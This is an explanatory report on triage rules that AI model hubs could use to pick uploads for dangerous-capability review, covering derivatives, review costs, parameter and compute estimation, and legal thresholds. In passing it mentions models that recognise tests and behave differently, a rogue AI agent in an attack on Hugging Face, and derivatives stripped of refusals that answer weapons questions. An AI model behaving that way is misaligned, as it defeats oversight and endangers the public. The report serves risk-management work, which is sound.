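# Triage rules for deciding which uploaded AI models need capability review

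## What a model hub receives and what it checks today

A model hub is a website where anyone can publish AI model files for others to download. The largest, Hugging Face, held about three million public models in 2026. Others include ModelScope, which the Chinese company Alibaba runs, and Civitai, which specialises in image generation. Most uploads are harmless, such as speech recognisers, drawing styles and small models that match search queries to documents. A few might help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. Downloaded models run on the user's own computer, so a hub that later discovers the danger cannot recall the copies.

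A hub cannot carefully test every model before it spreads, because a careful test takes hours or days of expert time and thousands of uploads arrive every day. It therefore needs a triage rule, which uses easily obtained facts about each upload to decide which ones go to capability review. A capability review is testing or expert assessment of whether a model can materially help with serious harm, such as biological weapons or major cyberattacks. A fact that sends an upload to review is called a trigger. The candidate triggers are the model's size, the amount of computation used to train it, its descent from a model known to be dangerous, its use of biological data, and the purpose its uploader declares. How far a hub can trust any of these depends on what the upload contains and who uploaded it.

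### The files in an upload

An upload is a repository, in effect a folder with a version history. Weight files take up most of its space. They hold the numbers (the weights, or parameters) that a model learned in training, arranged in rectangular arrays called tensors. In safetensors, a common format on Hugging Face, the first eight bytes of the file give the length of a header. The header lists each tensor's name, numerical precision, shape and position in the file, and the numbers follow it. A hub can read the header without loading the model, and can calculate the parameter count by multiplying the dimensions of each tensor and adding the results. A tensor of shape 4,096 by 4,096, for example, holds 16,777,216 parameters.

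Uploaders usually include a configuration file and a tokenizer with the weights. The configuration file names the model's architecture and gives settings such as the number of layers. The tokenizer splits text into the units the model processes. The model card is the uploader's own description, with free text and machine-readable fields for details such as licence, language and base model.

Uploaders can change any of this after publication. A model that passed review can later have different weights under the same name, so a triage rule has to run again whenever the weight files change.

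### Originals and derivatives

Few uploaders train a model from nothing. Most start from somebody else's, and they do so in several ways that leave quite different traces.

A fine-tune is an existing model trained further on new data, such as medical questions. It normally keeps the original's architecture but has somewhat different weights. A merge combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, in the simplest case by averaging them, and needs no training data. A quantized copy is the same model at lower numerical precision. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size, which often decides whether the model fits on a home computer. An adapter is a small file of weight changes that works only when loaded with its base model. Although the file is small, the pair can do whatever the base can do and perhaps more. In distillation, a developer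 trains a new model on the outputs of another one. This transfers abilities without copying weights, so the new model can have a different architecture and need not resemble the other model numerically.

People often use these derivatives instead of the originals. In late October 2026, four of the thirty top trending entries in *Models*, Hugging Face's public listing, were versions of one model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The original had about 117,000 downloads, while a quantized copy from a different account had 1.38 million. The other two came from accounts whose model names advertised the removal of the original's refusals. A reviewer who looked only at original releases would have missed the quantized copy, which had nearly twelve times as many downloads as the original.

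Hugging Face's August 2026 report on open models, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, growing by roughly 180 to 210 repositories a day. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized copies and builds ready for fine-tuning, is the third-largest source of derivatives in that count, after Alibaba and Google.

Counts of Qwen derivatives vary a good deal with the method of counting. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report, gave more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. According to Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, about twice the figure that Hugging Face published in the same week. The counts differ partly because a model's lineage, the record of which models it came from, rests largely on a field that uploaders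 fill in and the hub does not verify.

### How many uploads, and who downloads them

Hugging Face published its August report on the 14th. According to the Chinese news article *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from 华尔街见闻, the number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million over the first seven months of 2026. That is a net gain of 530,000, or about 2,400 a day (2,300 to 2,500, depending on the exact date of the last count). The true intake must be higher, since the net figure leaves out models that were added and then removed during the period. Growth had not slowed by late October, when the hub's own listing stood at 3,192,960.

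At 2,400 uploads a day, spending one hour reviewing each would take 300 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, and a serious capability review takes far longer than an hour.

AI agents now upload repositories too. About one in seven new repositories in September 2026 came from AI-agent software, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the hub's autumn report. That figure covers datasets and applications as well as models, and it includes only software that identifies itself as an agent. This matters for a triage rule mostly because an uploader can use such software to try many small variations on a model with very little effort.

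Downloads are extremely uneven. In the August figures, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads over their whole lifetime, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. On a base of 2.96 million, that 1.5% is about 44,000 repositories. (Hugging Face's spring report put the share of models below 200 downloads at only about half. The two figures are too far apart for a few months' growth to explain, and presumably rest on different methods.)

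Download counts can help a hub decide which of two suspicious models to look at first, but they are a poor reason to skip one. If a hub reviewed only the popular 1.5%, it would often act too late, because a download count does not exist until after publication. The spring report found that engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so most of the interested people will often have the file before the review starts. Download counts would also direct reviewers to the wrong models. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, an analyst firm's commentary, observes that no model published in 2026 reached the year's top 25 by downloads. One small model for comparing sentences, by then several years old, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, many of them presumably from automated systems fetching the same file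 repeatedly. Finally, a weapons-relevant model can do its damage through a single user who wants it for that purpose, and 200 downloads are enough to include that user.

### What hubs check now

Hubs already check uploads, and their most automated check is for malicious code. Many developers used to store weights in pickle, an older Python format. A pickle file can run commands on the computer that opens it, so an attacker can hide a virus in what looks like a model. Hugging Face runs antivirus software on uploaded files and lists the functions that a pickle file would call. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only numbers and a description of them. These measures don't test what a model can do once it is running. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens would pass the scan because its file contains only ordinary numbers.

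Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual material involving children, harassment and unlawful content, among other things. Its staff rely heavily on reports from users. They can attach a warning to a repository, restrict access to it, take it down or ask the uploader to make changes.

Hubs also offer gating, which uploaders normally choose for themselves. To get access to a gated model, a user has to log in, share contact details and accept the uploader's terms. Approval is then either automatic or up to the uploader. Companies often use gates to enforce a licence. Voluntary gating fails as a safety measure when an uploader wants a dangerous model to spread, because that uploader will leave the gate off.

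*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, 2024) gives the best account of how these controls worked in practice, based on incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai. In the best-known Hugging Face case, in 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open language model on posts from a notoriously abusive section of the forum 4chan and published it. Researchers objected publicly, a long argument followed on the model's discussion page, and Hugging Face restricted access and then disabled downloads. At Civitai, the dispute was over image models that reproduce the likeness of real people, which some users used to make sexual images of those people without their consent.

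Gorwa and Veale point out that models are awkward to moderate because in some respects they contain content and in others they are open-ended tools. They group the industry's responses into licensing, restrictions on access and use, automated content moderation, and open policy development. All of these are useful, but none involves measuring what a model can do. In the 4chan case, anyone who read the description or tried a few prompts could see the offence, so outsiders could raise concerns. But a model that is unusually good at planning a cyberattack may have an unremarkable name, give polite responses, and have received no complaints.

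A capability review has to find out what such a model can do, which is harder than checking whether it will answer. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an open Chinese model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refuses, but an answer could be a textbook paragraph or a competent laboratory protocol, and only someone with the right expertise or a well-designed test can tell how much it would help. Conversely, a model that refuses everything on the day of the review may still have the knowledge, and MacCarthy notes that users can strip the safety controls from some open models in minutes.

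No large hub has announced that it reviews models' capabilities before publishing them. Some developers test their own models and report the results on the model card. These results are valuable, but to the hub they are still claims made by the uploader.

### Government testing

In the summer of 2026, a hub with no testing staff largely could not rely on test results from the US government. After an executive order in early June, the White House drafted a framework for voluntary pre-release testing of advanced models, and officials previewed it to AI companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applied to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either, and it excluded open models. It also stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

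Accounts differ on how broad the exemption is. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described it as covering open-weight models made by US companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three anonymous sources who said the policy would exempt open models in general, and MacCarthy likewise takes the exemption to include Chinese models. Under either account, a hub could receive an American open-weight model with no result from this framework.

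The exemption may not have lasted. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies at the same August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) said the White House was reportedly preparing to do so. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

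MacCarthy argues that government oversight should include open models, because whatever justifies it for closed models applies equally to open ones. The usual objection is that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. This weakens the case for testing safeguards, but it does much less to weaken the case for testing capabilities, since removing a model's refusals does not remove the knowledge behind them. Even if MacCarthy's view prevailed, a voluntary programme for the most advanced models would be of limited help to a hub, because it would cover only a limited number of releases by large developers. It would not cover a merged model published by a hobbyist, and the hub would still have to work out whether that model descends from one the government had tested.

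### What the uploader states and what the hub can compute

The hub relies on the uploader's word for some facts about an upload, and can work out others from the files or its own records. Every trigger relies on one kind of fact or the other, and the two kinds fail in different ways.

| Property | Where the hub gets it | What a misleading value costs the uploader |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, training data, training compute | Model card | A line of text, or silence |
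| Base model | Model card field | A line of text, or silence |
| Number, shape and precision of tensors | Header of the weight file | Restructuring the weights so that the model still works |
| Exact match with an earlier file | Hash (a short digital summary) of the file | Any change to the file, however small |
| Resemblance to another model's weights | The full weight file | Changing many weights, with some risk to performance |
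| Performance on a test | Running the model | Training the model to do badly on the test |

Declared properties are very easy to collect and to falsify, and they are often missing. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A rule that sends a model to review because its card mentions virology will therefore mainly catch honest or careless uploaders, and it gives uploaders a small reason to write less. Such a rule still has some value, because many risky models probably come from people who aren't trying to hide anything.

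Computed properties are harder to fake, but they still need interpretation. The October listing shows 763 billion parameters for the original DeepSeek model and 197 billion for its quantized copy. The copy may be missing part of the model, or the displayed figure may be lower because the format packs several low-precision numbers into one stored value. A rule with a size threshold between the two figures would treat the models differently, although the copy may well have most of the original's abilities.

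The checks also differ in the resources they require. Reading a header involves only a small fraction of the file, and comparing hashes takes even less work. Comparing weights means reading the whole file, which is 763 gigabytes for a 763-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Running the model requires specialised hardware, and judging its answers may require a specialist. A hub can read headers and compare hashes for every upload, compare weights for many, and run and judge very few.

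The two kinds of property are most useful together. If a card names a particular base model and the tensor shapes don't fit it, either the card is wrong or the uploader has altered the architecture. The hub can detect this mismatch by reading only the file's header. A match is weaker evidence, because thousands of unrelated uploads can share a popular architecture. If the uploader leaves the base-model field blank, the hub has no claim to test.

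## Deciding what the rule must catch and how to score it

A hub has to decide which uploads it wants to catch before it can choose its triggers. It could target new models with dangerous capability, derivatives that add or restore such capability, or derivatives that someone has modified to remove refusals. These targets overlap, but a trigger that works well for one can be nearly useless for another.

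### Choosing the target

New models with dangerous general capability mostly come from developers who can afford large training runs, so parameter count and training compute are natural triggers for reviewing them. Specialised biological models may be dangerous at much smaller sizes, so a hub that wants to catch them needs a trigger based on subject matter.

Size is little help in triaging derivatives, because a fine-tune that adds expert knowledge of pathogens has the same number of parameters as thousands of harmless fine-tunes of the same base model. To find it, the hub needs to know which model the upload was derived from, using the model card or a comparison of weights, and something about its training data.

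Derivatives with their refusals removed are the easiest to find, because their uploaders usually advertise the change. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of them, including hundreds made from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. A search for a few words in model names would find many of these derivatives, but most of them probably lack dangerous knowledge.

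*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying the share of harmful requests it complies with by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related technical knowledge. If a model complies with 10% of the requests and scores 60% on the test, the product is 0.06, and removing its refusals raises it to 0.60. A small model that guesses among four options will score about 25%, so even full compliance would only raise its product to about 0.25, the level expected from guessing. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap between versions with and without safeguards grew with model size.

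A hub should therefore test a base model with its refusals removed. If that version is harmless, copies don't need review just because they lack refusals. If it is dangerous, the base becomes a flagged base model, meaning that the hub checks or restricts its descendants, including the copies without refusals.

OpenAI did something like this with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, then compared it with three Chinese open models that they had not trained this way. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the company concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models already available.

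The hub has to decide whether to judge a model against a fixed standard or against existing technology. OpenAI gave particular weight to differential harm, the harm a release adds to what existing technology already allows. Petropoulos and colleagues object that this baseline shifts with each release. If every release is allowed to be slightly more capable than the last, a series of acceptable steps can lead to a model that nobody would have accepted at the start. A fixed standard seems better for deciding which models to flag. Differential harm is still relevant to what the hub does next, since withholding a model achieves less when an equally capable one is easy to download.

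In the calculations below, an upload, whether original or derivative, is dangerous if a thorough capability review would find that it could materially help someone cause serious harm.

### What a review can establish

Even a thorough review only estimates what a model can do. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that testing an open model only as released can miss much of the risk, because users can fine-tune, merge or otherwise alter it. They call for tampering evaluations, which test the model after such changes. They examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, one per organisation, and found tampering evaluations only for gpt-oss, though they note that developers may have run tests without reporting them. A hub that wants such results will mostly have to run the evaluations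 itself.

There is no standard procedure for testing how models respond to tampering. Results vary with the kind of change and its settings, and trying every combination would be impractical. Researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, with much less adversarial work on merging, quantization or distillation, all of which are common on hubs. Casper and colleagues also list evaluating thousands of models as a separate unsolved problem. New models arrive constantly, their architectures differ, and each tampering test involves modifying a model as well as running it.

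Automated screening is feasible for some narrow harms. An August 2026 update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the nonprofit AI Forensics, describes a prototype that tests whether apps hosted on Hugging Face can make sexual images of people without their consent. AI Forensics ran the prototype on the site and found apps that could. But software can recognise a nude image far more easily than it can judge whether a laboratory protocol would work.

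A test of knowledge may miss a dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. A high score may also overstate the practical danger. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted basic virology-related laboratory work over eight weeks, some with language models and some with only the internet. One model of that period had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet access to models had no significant effect on whether participants completed all three core tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, which today's models far surpass, and METR notes that such trials may understate how much a model can help a more practised user.

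### Recall, precision and false positives

Recall is the share of truly dangerous uploads that the rule sends to review. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless uploads that it sends there. Precision is the share of uploads sent to review that are truly dangerous, and it depends on the other two and on how rare dangerous uploads are:

precision = (recall × dangerous uploads) ÷ (recall × dangerous uploads + false-positive rate × harmless uploads)

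Suppose a hub receives 2,400 uploads a day and 2 of them are dangerous. The 2 is only illustrative, because nobody knows the real number. A rule with 90% recall catches 1.8 dangerous uploads a day on average. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also sends 119.9 of the 2,398 harmless uploads to review. Reviewers therefore see about 122 uploads a day, of which about 2 are dangerous, so precision is 1.5%.

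| Recall | False-positive rate | Uploads to review per day | Precision | Dangerous uploads missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 242 | 0.8% | 7 |
| 90% | 5% | 122 | 1.5% | 73 |
| 90% | 1% | 26 | 7.0% | 73 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 4 | 43% | 73 |
| 50% | 5% | 121 | 0.8% | 365 |

The size of the queue depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, because nearly all uploads are harmless. Recall barely affects the queue but determines how many dangerous models get through. If only two uploads a month were dangerous, precision at the same settings would fall to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000 flagged uploads. Overall accuracy is a useless score here, because a rule that never sent anything to review would be right about 99.9% of uploads.

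Recall is harder to measure than precision. The hub learns the outcome of every review, which is all it needs to calculate precision, but a dangerous model that the rule misses looks just like the harmless uploads around it. In the example, the hub passes about 2,280 uploads a day, including one dangerous model every five days. Auditors would have to review about 11,400 randomly chosen passed uploads to expect to find one dangerous model, so a hub needs a way of sampling them that takes fewer reviews.

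Counting uploads can also overstate how well a rule aimed at derivatives works. If 300 copies of a flagged model are uploaded and the rule stops 299, recall is 99.7%, but anyone can still download the remaining copy. The hub should therefore also record how many distinct dangerous models remain available in at least one copy.

### Missed models and wrongful holds

In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger version of gpt-oss, which had over three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, even though existing copies survive.

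Each wrongful hold does less damage, but there are many more of them. The example rule would hold about 44,000 harmless uploads a year. Some would be trivial, but others would be models for languages that large companies neglect, or models that a hospital wants to run on site because patient data can't leave the building. Security teams also depend on open models. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) credits an open-weight Chinese model with containing a rogue OpenAI agent during an attack on Hugging Face. A rule broad enough to catch every model with strong hacking skills would probably have caught the Chinese model.

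Uploaders who object to checks can also move to another hub. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes Hugging Face as the only major hub with built-in security scanners, so they already have alternatives. A model that moves to a smaller site will probably reach fewer people, but the original hub can no longer see who downloads it or what they make from it.

Supporters of wide triggers point out that release is permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button". It argues that the lack of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety, and that without advance testing, the world may discover a dangerous threshold only after somebody has misused a model that crossed it. One company's caution does not help much, since another can publish a similar model with minimal evaluation. The paper adds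 that a single serious misuse could turn the public against open models altogether, which should concern people who favor openness.

The argument for a narrow rule is that a broad one would harm the wider open ecosystem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, covers only models near the frontier in areas relevant to risk. Tse, Galeev and colleagues want to focus attention on the releases with the largest consequences, "without imposing frictions on the broader open ecosystem". They think openness helps outsiders check developers' claims, lets poorer research groups build on existing work, and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology.

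The two camps are closer than they first appear. Tse and colleagues also say that triggers for testing open models should be more conservative than those for closed ones, because a developer can't monitor or restrict an open model after release. Özcan and colleagues reject one-size-fits-all rules and want requirements that rise with capability. In practice, the two camps disagree about how much to worry about models below the frontier. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest models need so much hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them. This counts against the narrow view, because a smaller model with one dangerous speciality could run on far more people's machines.

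In the example, the hub holds about 67 harmless uploads for each dangerous one it catches. Holding each upload for an hour is a very small burden if it stops a model that could help somebody make a pathogen. A month-long hold would be a serious burden on people who have done nothing wrong, so the hub would need much better evidence before imposing one. A hub can use broad triggers for quick checks, but should reserve long holds for uploads that do badly on those checks.

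### What a review costs

Published prices for evaluations range from less than $1 to nearly $2 million. Automated benchmarks are at the low end. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) reported that, at April 2025 prices, testing a 90-billion-parameter open model cost $0.57 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and $2.26 on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The same tests cost $81 and $197 on GPT-4.5, an expensive closed model. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reported costs of $2 to $50 per run for the ten best models on a benchmark of security-detection work, and found no clear relation between price and performance among those ten.

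Tests in which a model works through long tasks cost more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one full run of PaperBench, which asks a model to reproduce research papers, at about $9,500. Repeating a test eight times to check that the result is reliable costs roughly eight times as much. In UK AISI's hacking tests, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each. For example, fifty tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $5,000.

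Limiting spending on these tests affects the results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replayed completed attempts as though each had stopped at a spending limit of 80 cents. Success on Cybench rose with the budget, but by very different amounts across models. A hub with a tight limit will clear some models that would have succeeded with a slightly higher one.

Expert evaluation takes weeks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of two Claude models got about one week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A laboratory trial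 takes longest. The one METR describes occupied four people for more than a year and cost $1.9 million.

Suppose a hub spends $10,000 a day on reviews, or $3.65 million a year. This fits a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, which suggested that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. The table assumes three experts at $1,000 each per working day, because Charnock and colleagues give durations but no prices.

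| Type of review | Cost per model | Reviews on $10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond and Cybench, one run each on an open model | $2.83 | About 3,500 a day |
| One $50 run of an agent benchmark | $50 | 200 a day |
| The same benchmark, eight runs | $400 | 25 a day |
| Fifty hacking tasks, ten attempts each | $5,000 | 2 a day |
| Three experts for 20 business days | $60,000 | 1 every 6 days |
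| Laboratory trial with novices | $1.9 million | 1 every 190 days |

At published prices, running the two short benchmarks on all 2,400 daily uploads would cost the hub about $6,800. The actual cost would be higher because those prices are for models that a commercial service already had running. The hub would have to load each upload onto suitable hardware, find the right base for each adapter, and work out what to do with models that don't produce text.

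Each of the 122 uploads in the example queue would get $82, enough for one agent benchmark but not for repeated runs or expert review. Expert capacity would fall short even if the triggers were perfect, because the rule catches about eleven dangerous models in the six days that one expert review takes.

The results of cheap tests must therefore determine which models get expensive ones. According to Hugging Face's article, researchers have cut the cost of ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping almost the same ranking of models. For tests in which models act as agents, they have cut it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 at best, so screening for hacking ability will remain relatively expensive.

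### When to review

Only a review before publication can stop the first copy from leaving the hub, but it also imposes the longest delay. Even with unlimited staff, if each of the 122 uploads a day waited for a one-week evaluation, about 850 would be on hold at any time. A 20-business-day evaluation would raise that to about 3,400. An automated test that finished within a day would hold only about 120.

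Publishing first and reviewing afterwards spares harmless uploaders the wait for review, and hubs already handle malicious code this way. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a model containing code that would give an attacker remote control of a user's computer. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report. At three million downloads a month, gpt-oss would be downloaded about 200,000 times in two days, while an obscure fine-tune might be downloaded two or three times. METR recommends slow trials after release only where a developer can reverse the decision, and publishing weights can't be reversed.

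A hub could also wait to review a model until its downloads pass a threshold. This would reduce the workload because few uploads become popular. If suspicious uploads are downloaded as often as other uploads, a threshold of 200 downloads would cut the number to review from 122 a day to about 18. But every dangerous model could then be downloaded 200 times before the hub reviewed it, and an uploader can restart the count with almost no effort by publishing the same file under another name.

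If an upload does badly on a quick test, a hub could take a middle course between holding and publishing it by limiting access to identified researchers until an expert has looked at it. Casper and colleagues discuss a similar approach, staged deployment, in which a developer gives a limited group access before a full release. Some copies may still leak, but research can continue in the meantime. Large developers could avoid most of the delay by submitting their weights several weeks before launch, as some already do with outside testers. A hobbyist who finishes a fine-tune in the evening will want to publish it the same night, so a one-day automated check is about as much delay as a hub can reasonably ask of them.

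## Using model size: parameter count and declared training compute

Size is one of the easiest things for a hub to check about an upload, and laws on advanced AI often use some measure of it. One measure is parameter count, which the hub can work out from the files. The other is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train the model. Weight files don't normally record this number, so the hub has to trust the uploader's figure or make its own estimate.

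### Counting parameters from the header

Hugging Face's documentation page *Metadata Parsing* shows that a hub can read a model file's header with only two small requests to the server. For GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the tensors add up to 137,022,720 parameters at 32 bits each. BLOOM, a much larger model from a research collaboration, has 176 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Developers usually split a model of BLOOM's size over several files, each with its own header, and include an index of which file holds each tensor. The hub reads all the headers and adds up the parameter counts.

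Some of the numbers in a weight file aren't learned parameters. The file for GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open language model, has 20.6 billion 16-bit numbers and 185 million 8-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers are copies of a fixed table that stops the model from looking ahead in the text, with one copy for each of the 44 layers. Including them would raise the count by less than 1%, so a triage rule can ignore the difference. Hugging Face's software for reading headers recognises an optional field in which the uploader states the total number of parameters. A hub can calculate the total from the tensor shapes, so it has no reason to rely on that field.

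The header of a quantized copy can understate the model's parameter count. Some 4-bit formats pack eight parameters into one 32-bit integer, so the header of an 8-billion-parameter model may list only about a billion stored numbers. The configuration file normally gives the number of bits per parameter and names any layers left at full precision, so the hub can calculate the true count. GGUF, a popular format for running quantized models at home, avoids the problem because its header gives each tensor's original dimensions.

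A hub that estimated parameter counts from file size would badly underestimate some heavily compressed models. One example is Bonsai-27B, which stores 27 billion parameters at 1.125 bits each and takes up 3.9 gigabytes. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a file of that size would hold about 2 billion. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) includes Bonsai in its review of fifteen notable releases from June and July. According to the review, the model keeps roughly 90% of the 16-bit version's benchmark scores and runs on a laptop.

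### Which parameters to count

Many of the largest open models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few of the model's many groups of parameters, called experts, process each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion, called its active parameters, for any one token. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of about 1,500 prominent open language models, sorts mixture-of-experts models by total parameters, as does Hugging Face's review.

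A triage rule should measure a mixture-of-experts model's size by its total parameter count, because the model can store knowledge in any of its experts and the header gives the total directly. The rule should estimate training compute from the active parameter count, because each training token passes through only the active parameters. The hub needs the number of experts per token from the configuration file to calculate the active count.

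A repository can hold several models, so a hub should count the parameters of each model that a user could load separately and apply the rule to the largest. Accounts that publish quantized copies often put a dozen versions of one model in the same repository, and adding up twelve copies of an 8-billion-parameter model would give 96 billion. Hugging Face's review left Giga-World-1 out of its size chart because the release was a bundle of models with no single parameter count.

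Adapters cause the opposite error. Suppose an uploader fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common way of making an adapter. One of the model's tensors is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million parameters. LoRA leaves that tensor unchanged and trains two smaller ones, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original. Together, the two have 131,072 parameters, 1/128 as many as the original. If the uploader does this for all seven large tensors in each of the model's 32 layers, the adapter has 41.9 million parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 84 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the base model.

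A rule with a threshold of one billion parameters would pass this adapter as a tiny model, although the model the user runs has about 8.07 billion. Once the hub has matched the adapter to a base model, it should therefore add the base's parameters to the count. Even without a match, the adapter's header gives the dimensions of the tensors it modifies. In this example, those tensors hold 7.0 billion parameters in the base, so the base has at least that many.

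### Estimating training compute

A simple formula gives the training compute of most language models:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the active ones, for a mixture-of-experts model) and D is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 6ND in total.

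An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens used about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens adds 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 1/150,000 of the original amount. A rule that counts only the new compute will miss nearly every fine-tune, including one trained entirely on text about pathogens.

The estimate of training compute depends heavily on whether it uses total or active parameters. For a model with DeepSeek-R1's dimensions and 15 trillion training tokens, the active count gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold for its strictest rules, while the total count gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well above it.

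Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. In one example, a developer trains a language model with a billion parameters for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which at half their peak speed comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the same speed, the fine-tune above would take one H100 less than three hours.

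The formula leaves out the compute used to generate training data. A developer may have one model write a large amount of text, discard most of it and train another model on the rest. If the text isn't publicly accessible, the Commission requires a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps ten to count the compute for all 100. A hub that knows only the parameter count and the number of training tokens will underestimate compute for such a model.

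### Thresholds in law

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, though some models above this threshold may not qualify and some below it may. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission's official summary, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, confirms that they guide enforcement, which began on 2 August 2026.

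Under the guidelines, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model above, a third is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or another 5 trillion tokens of training. The example fine-tune used 1/50,000 of that. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this test and calls the test "primarily forward-looking".

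The EU AI Act treats the first upload of a model to a hub as placing it on the market, and the uploader is normally the provider. Hosting the file does not make the hub a provider. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, criticises the Act for a gap in how it covers models that developers are still testing internally. That gap matters little to a hub, which only receives models that someone has decided to publish.

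The main American thresholds are ten times higher than the EU's upper one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the total under both laws includes compute used to fine-tune or further train an earlier model. Both laws put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

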